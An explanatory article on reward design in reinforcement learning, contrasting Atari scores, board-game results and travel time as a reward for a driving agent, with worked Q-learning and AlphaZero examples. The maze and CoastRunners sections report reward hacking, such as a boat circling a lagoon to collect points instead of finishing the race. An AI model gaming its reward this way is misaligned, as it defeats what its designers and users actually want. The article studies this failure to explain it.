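# Why a game score is enough reward in Atari and board games, and travel time is not enough for steering a car

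## Reward, return and the steering example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of that number in future. Nobody has to show it the correct move. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists uses that include board games, arcade games, energy management, car driving and the navigation of balloons in the stratosphere.

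Atari and board games already have a score or a winner, so the designer hardly has to think about the reward. Driving has no built-in equivalent. Travel time is a poor reward for steering, even though it is easy to measure and passengers care about it, for two largely unrelated reasons. It omits most of what people want from a driver, and it gives a beginner almost no information about which turns of the wheel made the trip longer or shorter.

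### The learning loop

Researchers call the learning program the *agent* and everything outside it the *environment*. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent. For a driving program, it includes the car as well as the road, because the program can only send commands to the car and observe how it responds.

The agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera image and a speed reading. It then chooses an *action*, such as turning the wheel two degrees to the left. The action changes the environment, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The agent then receives a new observation and the loop repeats. Observations can be incomplete (a camera does not show the cyclist behind the lorry), so the agent often has to act without information it needs. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, such as one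 game or one trip.

The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose policy must output a steering angle and an acceleration. In recent systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning changes the network's internal numbers so that it picks different actions.

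The agent's aim is a large total, which can mean giving up some reward now for more later. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. If the agent takes $T$ actions and receives the reward $r_t$ after action number $t$, the return is

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Traffic and opponents vary, so the same policy's return differs from one episode to the next. Researchers therefore compare policies by their *expected return*, the average over many episodes.

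Many algorithms work with a slightly different sum, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_\gamma = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

This is *discounting*, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 actions from now counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, but it can also change which behaviour is best. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 now counts for more than a reward of 2 ten actions later, which is discounted to 0.70. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat the discount factor as part of the problem that a designer sets, along with the reward, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode.

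A reward is a score for an action and doesn't identify a better one. If a driving agent turns the wheel two degrees to the left and receives −0.1, it can't tell from that number whether three degrees would have been better. It can find out only by trying something else on another occasion. According to Knox and colleagues, many learning algorithms roughly alternate between estimating from experience how good a policy is and using that estimate to choose a new policy.

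### A trip, a video game and a board game

The following driving task is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A car has to drive 10 km, which takes a good driver 600 seconds. The agent steers and sets the speed by issuing 10 control commands a second, so a good trip takes 6,000 commands. The reward is −1 per second, or −0.1 after each command, until the episode ends. The episode ends when the car arrives or after 1,800 seconds, whichever comes first.

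The agent seeks the largest return, so the reward is negative to make the shortest trip that reaches the destination have the largest return. Without discounting, a good trip has a return of −600. An agent that never finds the way gets −1,800, the same as one that leaves the car parked. A policy that takes 590 seconds nine times out of ten and runs out of time on the tenth has an expected return of −711, which is worse than the −620 of a policy that always takes 620 seconds.

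"Minimise travel time" doesn't specify what happens after a crash, so the designer has to choose a rule. If a crash ends the episode, it also stops the penalty of −1 per second, so crashing early gives a higher return than arriving. If the episode continues, the penalty accumulates until the time limit.

In an Atari game, the reward is the number of points the player gains after each action. Pac-Man, for example, gives small rewards often, one for each pellet. Defazio and Graepel (2014), who worked with 55 Atari games, note that most have short episodes and show the player a score that can serve as the reward "without issue". In a board game such as Go, the reward is 0 after every move until the last, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Agents have learned to play very well from both kinds of reward.

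| | Car trip | Atari game | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | camera images, speed, position | the screen | the position on the board |
| Action | steering and speed | joystick and button | a move |
| Reward | −0.1 after each command | points gained | 0 until the end, then +1 or −1 |
| End of the episode | arrival, or 1,800 seconds | end of the game | end of the game |
| Source of the reward | whoever trains the agent | the game's makers | the rules of the game |

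### Sparse rewards and the cost of learning from them

The board-game reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero or uninformative at almost every step. The car's reward is also sparse. It is never zero, but it is uninformative because every command, good or bad, brings −0.1 until the trip ends. The rewards from two trips differ only in when the penalties stop.

Other researchers also use "sparse" this way. *Automating Vehicles by Deep Reinforcement Learning using Task Separation with Hill Climbing* (2017) uses "maximal sparse" for a reward of −1 at every step until the vehicle reaches its target. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) gives a small taxi game as an example of a sparse-reward task, although the agent loses 1 point for each action. The agent's only positive reward is 20 points for completing the task, and the episode ends after at most 200 actions.

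Sparse rewards make it hard to work out which of many earlier actions caused a later reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". They illustrate it with a toy task in which the agent makes a series of two-way choices and receives 1 if it reaches a particular square and 0 otherwise. Only the first choice affects the outcome, but an agent that sees the reward arrive just after its last choice cannot immediately tell that the last choice was irrelevant.

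Luck also makes it harder to learn steering from travel time. A trip might take 640 seconds because the agent wobbled across its lane near the start, or because it steered perfectly and met several red lights. The return is −640 either way, so the agent needs many more trips to separate the effect of its steering from the effect of the lights.

When the only reward is a win or a loss at the end, a learning algorithm needs a lot of data to learn how the earlier moves contributed to that result, as *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains. *Sample efficiency* describes how little experience an agent needs to reach a certain level of performance. An agent that learns to drive in a thousand trips is more sample-efficient than one that needs a million. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), which concerns a simulated car that learns to park,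 still associates "severe sample inefficiency" with objectives that give a reward only at the end.

### Two questions to ask of any reward

The *true objective* is what the people concerned want from the behaviour, whether or not anyone has written it down. In chess it is to win, while for a car it is a long and partly unspoken list that includes arriving soon. A reward is a designer's attempt to express the true objective in numbers, and one test of it is whether it ranks behaviours as people would.

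Any definition of return ranks episodes from best to worst. Knox and colleagues propose checking this ranking against people's judgement. Where people agree that one drive is better than another, the better drive should have the higher return. The test can't settle every case, because passengers, cyclists and taxi companies do not all want the same thing from a car, and where they disagree there is no single human ranking to match, but many cases are beyond dispute. A reward that ranks some behaviours differently from the true objective is a *misspecified reward*.

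Even a perfectly fair reward may come too late or too rarely, or vary too little with what the agent does, for the agent to work out what to change.

Gilbert and colleagues give two separate reasons why designers so often rewrite a reward. Sometimes the goal is hard to state, so designers use something they can measure instead. Nobody has a perfect definition of driving, for example, but everyone agrees that a car should not hit things. Sometimes the feedback is too rare. They compare a car that gets its reward only after a whole trip to a student whose only graded assignment is the final exam. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between success that is hard to define and a signal of success that is too sparse to learn from.

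A reward can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose an experienced examiner rides along on the 10 km trip and gives a single mark at the end, based on everything a sensible person would care about. Better drives get better marks, so the reward matches the right goal. But the agent has issued about 6,000 commands and has only one mark to judge them all by. A mark of 4 out of 10 does not show whether the agent drove badly at the roundabout or in the last bend.

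Gilbert and colleagues imagine the opposite case, in which an agent has to get through a maze. Its reward at each step is minus the square of its distance from the goal. Any step closer raises the reward at once, so the agent has plenty to learn from. But it may learn to walk around the outside of the maze and so reach the goal and earn a high return, although the designer wanted it to go through. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent earns high reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose.

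More practice can make up for a reward that is slow to learn from, but not for one that gives the wrong ranking. That ranking stays wrong however the agent learns, so Knox and colleagues evaluate rewards without regard to the learning algorithm. Under a misspecified reward, a better algorithm or a longer training run brings the agent closer to the behavior that the reward wrongly ranks highest. Whether a reward is too slow depends on the learner and how much it can practice. The examiner's single mark may be hopeless for one car on a public road but good enough for an agent that can drive millions of trips in a simulator, if anyone could automate the examiner.

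Driving research does not always separate rewards that make learning slow from rewards that set the wrong goal. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of work in the driving simulator CARLA, puts "sparse" and "poorly shaped" rewards under one heading. It includes both coarse rewards, which reduce sample efficiency, and single totals that hide trade-offs between several objectives, which have more to do with the goal. Some overlap is hard to avoid, since fixing one problem can cause the other. Designers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as *reward shaping*. A small bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane gives a beginner feedback at every command, but a driver who moves over to give a cyclist room loses that bonus.

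## How the Atari score trains an agent

Most Atari games already give the frequent feedback that the designer of a driving reward has to add by hand. The games' makers chose the points decades ago for human players, and an agent can learn from the same points with very few changes.

### From the game to the reward

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977 with a joystick and one button. Researchers run its games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console on an ordinary computer. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that connects a learning agent to such an emulator.

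At each step the agent receives the screen, an image of 160 by 210 pixels, and picks one of 18 combinations of joystick position and button. The software reads the player's score and subtracts the previous frame's score to get the reward. An agent that shoots an enemy worth 20 points gets a reward of 20 in that frame, and it gets 0 in any frame where the score stays the same.

These small rewards add up to exactly the final score. If $S_t$ is the score after frame $t$ and the game starts at $S_0 = 0$, the return without discounting is

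$$G = (S_1 - S_0) + (S_2 - S_1) + \dots + (S_T - S_{T-1}) = S_T$$

The agent gets feedback throughout the game, and its total reward ranks games in the same order as the scoreboard. Adding a hand-made bonus may change that order.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward to train the *deep Q-network*, or DQN, at the AI company DeepMind. They tested it on seven games, using the same network design and settings for each. DQN takes in the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. In most games it chooses a new action every fourth frame, or 15 times per second of play.

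The only change they made to the reward was to set every positive reward to +1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, leaving 0 unchanged. Researchers call this *reward clipping*. It deals with the differences between games' scoring systems. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) reports high scores ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Without clipping, a training setting that produces sensible corrections in one game could produce corrections that are far too large in another.

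### How a point reaches earlier actions

For each action $a$ the agent could take in situation $s$, DQN estimates the *action value*, $Q(s,a)$, which is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then plays as well as possible. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks at random so that it also tries actions with low estimates. DQN began with entirely random play and reduced the share of random actions to 10 per cent over the first million frames.

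The values improve through a method called *Q-learning*. After an action, the agent has a reward $r$ and a new situation $s'$. It then corrects its old estimate, by a rule that Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, write as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The term $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the value of the best action in the new situation. Multiplying it by the discount $\gamma$ and adding the reward gives a new estimate of the value of the action just taken. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference to add to the old estimate. If the game has just ended, there is no next action, so the $\gamma$ term is zero.

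In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent gets +1 when its opponent misses the ball and −1 when it misses the ball itself, as *Faster Deep Q-learning using Neural Episodic Control* (2018) explains. A game goes to 21 points. The rewards are already −1, 0 or +1, so clipping does not change them.

Suppose that every estimate starts at 0, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent holds its paddle still, and at that moment the ball slips past the opponent. The reward is +1, so the value of holding still in that situation becomes

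$$0 + 0.1\,[\,1 + 0.99 \times 0 - 0\,] = 0.1$$

In a later rally the agent is one decision away from the same situation. It moves its paddle up and gets no reward, but the best action in the next situation is now worth 0.1. The value of moving up becomes

$$0 + 0.1\,[\,0 + 0.99 \times 0.1 - 0\,] = 0.0099$$

An action that brought no points has now received a little credit for the point that followed. After many rallies, the credit reaches the stroke that won the point. If that stroke came 30 decisions, or two seconds, before the opponent missed, its value approaches $0.99^{30}$, or about 0.74, ignoring anything that happens after the point.

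Holding the paddle still at the end did not help win the point, because the ball was already out of the opponent's reach. Every action available at that late moment leads to the same +1, so Q-learning gradually gives them all the same value. At the moment of the stroke, some paddle movements lead to +1 and others to −1, so it gradually gives them different values.

Atari games have far too many possible screens for the agent to keep a separate number for each. DQN instead adjusts its network to move the output towards the new estimate, and this also changes its estimates for similar screens. It stores recent experience and trains on random samples of it, so it can learn many times from a single point.

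Mnih and colleagues plotted the predicted value during a short stretch of Seaquest, a submarine game. The value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and then fell back. The network had learned to predict points, so the agent could learn even from frames with no reward.

After training, DQN averaged 20 in Pong, winning almost every point, while an expert human player scored −3. It also beat the expert in Breakout, by 168 to 31, but scored only 1,705 in Seaquest against the expert's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed the weak results to some games needing a long-term strategy.

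### What makes these points easy to learn from

An untrained agent that presses buttons at random already scores points in most Atari games. A table in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists average scores for random play of 228 in Alien and 164 in Q*bert, compared with 7,128 and 13,455 for a professional human player. The random scores are low, but they are enough for the agent to start telling better actions from worse ones.

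Random play in Pong averages −20.7. Losing every point would give −21, so a random player wins about one point in every three games. The player also gets −1 for each point it loses, and a complete game contains at least 21 nonzero rewards. The car gets one informative number, at the end of its 10 km trip.

Losing a game also does no damage, and the software can start another one immediately. The console shows 60 frames a second, but Bellemare and colleagues could run the emulator at up to 6,000. At that speed, 200 million frames take about 9 hours instead of 39 days. Training takes longer because the network needs time to learn. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) reports about ten days for 200 million frames on one graphics processor.

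Some Atari games give rewards less often. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. The first crossing is the hard part, because the agent has no reward to learn from until then, and random play averages 0. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) compares six agents on Freeway after a short period of training. Four score 0, one scores 6.4 and one scores 33, which is above the human average of 30.

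### From 1,000 hours of play to two

To compare results across games, researchers put the score on a common scale:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

On the human-normalised scale, random play gets 0 per cent and the human reference player gets 100 per cent. In the DQN experiments, random play averaged −20.4 in Pong, the human player scored −3 and DQN scored 20, so DQN's human-normalised score was $(20 + 20.4)/(-3 + 20.4)$, or about 232 per cent.

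The best-known version of DQN, from 2015, trained on 200 million frames of each game, which is more than 900 hours of play at normal speed. Its median score over 57 games was 79 per cent of the human reference, so it was still below that reference in more than half of them.

Hessel and colleagues combined DQN with six later improvements in an agent called Rainbow. It matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames and finished with a median score of 223 per cent of human performance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) estimated from their chart that Rainbow's median score passed human level at about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play. He thought this was a lot for games that most people pick up in a few minutes.

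Those figures are now out of date. Much of the later work uses a benchmark called Atari 100K, which limits an agent to 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. At one decision every four frames, that is 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play per game. An agent called Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF) exceeded human performance within this limit in 2023, as one of its developers describes in the blog post *From "Bigger, Better, Faster" to "Smaller, Sparser, Stranger"*.

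| Agent | Frames per game | Hours of play | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 926 | median 79%, 57 games |
| Rainbow (2017) | 18 million | 83 | median 100%, 57 games |
| BBF (2023) | 0.4 million | 1.9 | median 92%, interquartile mean 105%, 26 games |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 0.4 million | 1.9 | median 71%, mean 157%, 26 games |
| MeanQ-BBF (2026) | 0.4 million | 1.9 | interquartile mean 96%, 26 games |

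The *interquartile mean* is the average of the middle half of the results. An ordinary mean can be misleading because agents score many times the human level in a few easy games. The BBF figures are the published ones, as listed in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) introduced MeanQ-BBF, which averages the value estimates of five BBF networks to make them less noisy. Its result of 96 per cent is lower than BBF's published result, but Feigenbaum and colleagues had limited computing power and trained both agents with fewer updates than BBF normally uses. BBF reached 84 per cent under the same conditions. MeanQ-BBF used about eight times as much computation as BBF.

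Other recent agents, such as DyMoDreamer, learn a model of the game and practise inside it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, train such a model to predict changes on the screen as well as whole images, and report gains of 10 to 45 per cent over the agents they built on, on several benchmarks including Atari 100K. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2, which searches through possible moves before each action, as the best agent on Atari 100K.

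This comparison does not show that agents now need 45 times less play than Rainbow for the same result, because the 26 games leave out those that need advanced exploration and the averages are of different kinds. The human reference is also low, since it comes from people with about two hours of practice. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares agents with human world records and finds that none reaches 80 per cent of the record on average.

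Agents now learn Atari games from far less play, although the reward is still the game score. Part of the gain comes from training more on the same experience. DQN updates its network once every four decisions, while BBF's best-performing version makes eight updates per decision. BBF also learns to predict its own internal description of future screens, so it can learn from frames where the score doesn't change.

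### How clipping changes the goal

With clipping, the agent trains on how often it scores rather than how many points it scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

In Ms. Pac-Man, an ordinary pellet is worth 10 points. After eating a special pellet, the player can catch four ghosts in a row for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points. If an agent has time either to catch all four ghosts or to eat five ordinary pellets, it would score 3,000 points for the ghosts or 50 for the pellets.

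| Behaviour | Points | Clipped return |
|---|---|---|
| Catch four ghosts | 3,000 | 4 |
| Eat five pellets | 50 | 5 |

Going after the ghosts earns far more points than eating the pellets, but it earns less clipped reward. An agent that learned perfectly from the clipped reward would therefore leave the ghosts alone. Clipping also distorts losses. In a game with penalties, gaining 10 points and then losing 500 would give a total clipped reward of zero.

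Clipping therefore makes the reward easier to learn from but a slightly inaccurate measure of the game score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says clipping is often acceptable but warns that it is "not the same as optimizing the original game score". Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards only in training and judged the agent by its real score, so any harm from clipping would show up in their results.

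*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) tested the effect of clipping by replacing it with Pop-Art, a method that keeps the real rewards and adjusts the scale of the network's learning targets during training. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games. The median difference in normalised score was only 0.4 per cent in Pop-Art's favour, so clipping did little harm in a typical game. The mean difference was 34 per cent, because clipping held the agent back a great deal in some games.

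Wayfarer, a more recent agent described in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), avoids clipping by using a formula close to a square root. The formula shrinks large returns while the network learns, and the agent reverses it before comparing actions. A return of 3,000 from the ghosts shrinks to about 54 and a return of 50 to about 6, so both are manageable and the ghosts are still worth more.

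Rainbow's training settings change the agent's goal in two other ways. Losing a life counts as the end of the game, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces a point 30 seconds away to only about 1 per cent of its value.

### Montezuma's Revenge and points that come too rarely

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground maze full of traps. The first points come from picking up a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down ladders, swing across on a rope and get past a rolling skull. The player usually loses a life after a mistake.

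Random play almost never gets that far. If an agent had to make ten correct choices in a row from 18 actions, random choices would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The real game allows some mistakes but requires many more than ten decisions. Hessel and colleagues use it to illustrate the limits of exploring by taking occasional random actions.

The Q-learning rule shows why more practice of the same kind doesn't help. If all the estimates are 0 and every reward is 0, the correction is $0.1\,[\,0 + 0.99 \times 0 - 0\,]$, which is 0. The agent can play thousands of games without learning that one room is closer to the key than another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, likewise attributes the difficulty to long stretches without reward.

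The score still describes the goal reasonably well. A player who gets further into the maze collects more treasure and scores more points, so the score ranks players correctly. But until the agent finds its first points, it has no reward to guide where it goes.

Wayfarer computes its reward from the images on the screen. It learns an internal map of which situations are close together in time and which are hard to travel between, such as two rooms joined by a single ladder. It uses the map to build skills for moving between regions, and rewards each skill for the distance covered on the map. A countdown clock on the screen could trigger such a reward even if the agent did nothing, so Lintunen and Machado designed the map to represent mainly what the agent can control.

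A separate network chooses among these skills and the ordinary joystick actions, and it learns only from the game score. The agent learns how to get around from the extra rewards and where to go from the score. Lintunen and Machado report the best results so far on ten especially hard Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of play. The largest gains were in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a detective game that also requires long exploration.

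A related problem occurs in Tennis, where Bellemare and colleagues found that their learning agents did worse than a policy that did nothing. An agent needs fairly elaborate play to win its first point, but it can easily avoid losing points by not serving. The game would then go on forever, so the software can end an episode after a fixed number of frames. The score ranks winning above not serving, but an agent new to the game learns not to serve much sooner than it learns to win.

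### CoastRunners and points for the wrong thing

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that is not part of the Atari collection. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

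OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players without needing to finish the course.

Circling the lagoon earns more points than finishing the race, so more training would only have made the agent better at circling. Montezuma's Revenge has the opposite problem, since its points reward roughly the right behavior but the agent can't find them.

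CoastRunners is one striking case, and we can't infer from it how common reward hacking is. Irpan, who collected many failures of reinforcement learning, considers it the exception. In his experience, agents much more often settle into a mediocre habit because they have not explored enough to find a better one.

Milder versions of the problem occur in Atari games. Emunds and colleagues trained several standard agents on Seaquest, where the player is supposed to rescue divers and surface for air as well as fight. The agents mostly shot enemies. In Kangaroo, they mostly dealt with threats and did much less of the climbing and fruit collecting that the researchers had drawn from the game's manual. This is a failure if people want the agent to play the game as its manual describes, but it matters little if they only want the highest score.

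Emunds and colleagues got more balanced play by giving each skill its own reward, which a language model wrote with the help of the manual. For CoastRunners, Irpan describes a simpler reward of +1 for finishing within a set time and 0 otherwise. Circling in the lagoon would then earn nothing, but the frequent points would also disappear, and an untrained agent that never finished in time would have nothing to learn from. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or feedback instead, and researchers have since trained Atari agents on people's comparisons of short clips.

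## How a win or a loss trains a board-game agent

In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. A game often exceeds 250 moves (*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, 2026), and the result, like the car's travel time, comes only at the end. Yet DeepMind's Go programs went from random moves to superhuman play in a few days with no other reward, so a late reward can't be the whole reason driving is harder.

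### A result that states the goal exactly

The rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go determine who has won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program for all three games that receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the aim is to win, nothing else about the game matters, such as whether the winner gave up its queen or took 200 moves, and nothing that happens away from the board can turn the win into a loss. A chess program can't collect +1 without winning, whereas the boat in CoastRunners could collect points without finishing the race.

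If the designer swapped the signs, so that a win brought −1 and a loss brought +1, the same training would produce an expert at losing. Losing takes skill when the opponent is also trying to lose, because a chess player would have to force the other side to deliver checkmate. The agent learns to win only because the reward is higher for winning, and in a board game the correct reward is easy to write down.

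Designers still have to choose how to score the game. Human Go players often stop before they have settled every boundary, and the usual scoring rules don't give a clear result for such a position. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore trained the program AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). They used the Chinese rules for its matches.

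A win by half a point also counts as much as a win by 50, which not everyone likes. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, complain that earlier Go programs stopped fighting for every point once the outcome was hard to reverse. Their reward for a win by $m$ points is

$$5 + 2\log_{10}(1 + m)$$

and a loss by $m$ points brings the same number with a minus sign. A certain win by half a point then earns 5.35. A gamble that wins by 50.5 points 85 per cent of the time, and otherwise loses by 1.5, earns 6.29 on average. An agent that maximised this reward perfectly would take the gamble and win fewer games. The extra term may produce livelier play, but the reward no longer ranks behaviour purely by the chance of winning.

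### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned first from expert human games and then by playing itself, and a version of it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero used no human games; it started from random moves and learned entirely by *self-play*, in which the same program plays both sides. AlphaZero applies nearly the same method to more games.

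A neural network takes the board position as input and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess at a policy. The other is a value $v$ between −1 and +1, which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is.

Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many lines of play from the current position. It uses the rules to work out the board after each simulated move. When a line reaches a position that the search has not examined before, the network estimates the position's value, and the program adds that estimate to the running average of every move that led there. If the line reaches the end of the game, the program uses the true result instead. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move in training.

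At each point in a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far for move $a$ in position $s$. $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have included it, and $N(s)$ is the number that have passed through the position. The right-hand term is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has hardly explored. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

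*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. This is move A in the table below, which uses invented numbers. The search has run 100 simulations, and $c$ is 1.5, Braun's value.

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
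| B | 0.30 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The network rated A highest, but the simulations have revealed the reply to it, so the next simulation tries B. If the averages stay as they are, then after 800 simulations the program will have tried A about 80 times, B about 700 times and C about 20 times, or 10, 87.5 and 2.5 per cent of the total. The program picks its move in proportion to these shares and stores them with the position.

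When the game ends, the program adds the result $z$ to every stored position, as +1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$ and $\pi_a$ is the search's share for it. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights in the network.) The left-hand term shrinks as the value estimate approaches the actual result. The right-hand term shrinks as the network's probabilities approach the search's shares. In the example it would fall from 1.16 to 0.44 if the network came to agree with the search completely. The improved network guides the searches in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

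### From one result to a target at every move

A 250-move game produces one result but up to 250 sets of search shares, so the network gets a correction for each move as well as for the game as a whole. In the example, it learns to prefer B to A in that position whether or not the player went on to win.

These corrections are useful because the network plays much better with search than without it. Playing strength in Go and chess is often measured by Elo rating, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75 per cent of their games. Silver and colleagues rated the finished AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. At every stage of training, the network can copy the stronger play it produces when combined with search.

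The search still depends on the final result. An untrained network's value estimates are meaningless, so the first reliable corrections come from positions near the end of a game, where simulations can reach a finished board. Once the network can evaluate those positions, a search that reaches them can improve the moves before them, and this continues back towards the opening. Q-learning spreads the value of a point in Pong back to earlier moves in much the same way, but AlphaZero can examine hundreds of continuations before each move.

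The value estimate has less to learn from, because it gets "only one noisy binary result per entire game" (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). A good move in a lost game is labelled −1, as is the blunder that lost it. Shallow searches would produce more games and so more results, but they would seldom improve on the network's own choice of move. KataGo, Wu's Go program, searches deeply on about a quarter of turns and quickly on the rest, and its network learns to imitate only the deep searches. Wu estimates that training without this mixture takes 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength.

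KataGo also predicts who will own each point of the board at the end. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the final ownership of the board shows where the mistake was, which the result alone does not. Without these predictions and similar ones for the final score, training took 1.65 times as long. The predictions are extra training targets rather than rewards, so they help with credit assignment without changing which player has won.

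A program can also learn from a late result without search. Liu and Wang's QZero plays Go without search and learns by a form of the Q-learning used for Atari. Its first three training runs collapsed, with the network giving identical outputs. Liu and Wang then began training by using the final result as the target for every move, and the next three runs all started learning. After five months on seven graphics processors, QZero reached the rank of 5 dan on an online Go server, which Liu and Wang estimate as an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. That is a strong amateur level, but about 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search.

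### Games, hours and playing strength

The results from 2017 are now history, but they show how much practice the method needed at first.

| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
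| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, and Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in chess and shogi. The short training times are a little misleading because Silver and colleagues generated AlphaZero's games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, which completed about 1,360 chess games a second.

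Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. Rewarding a program for winning does not limit it to the skill of the people it might have copied.

Later programs needed far less computing. KataGo trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and played 4.2 million games. It then won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had used 2,000 processors for about two weeks. David Wu, who developed KataGo, estimates that it used about 50 times less computing than ELF OpenGo.

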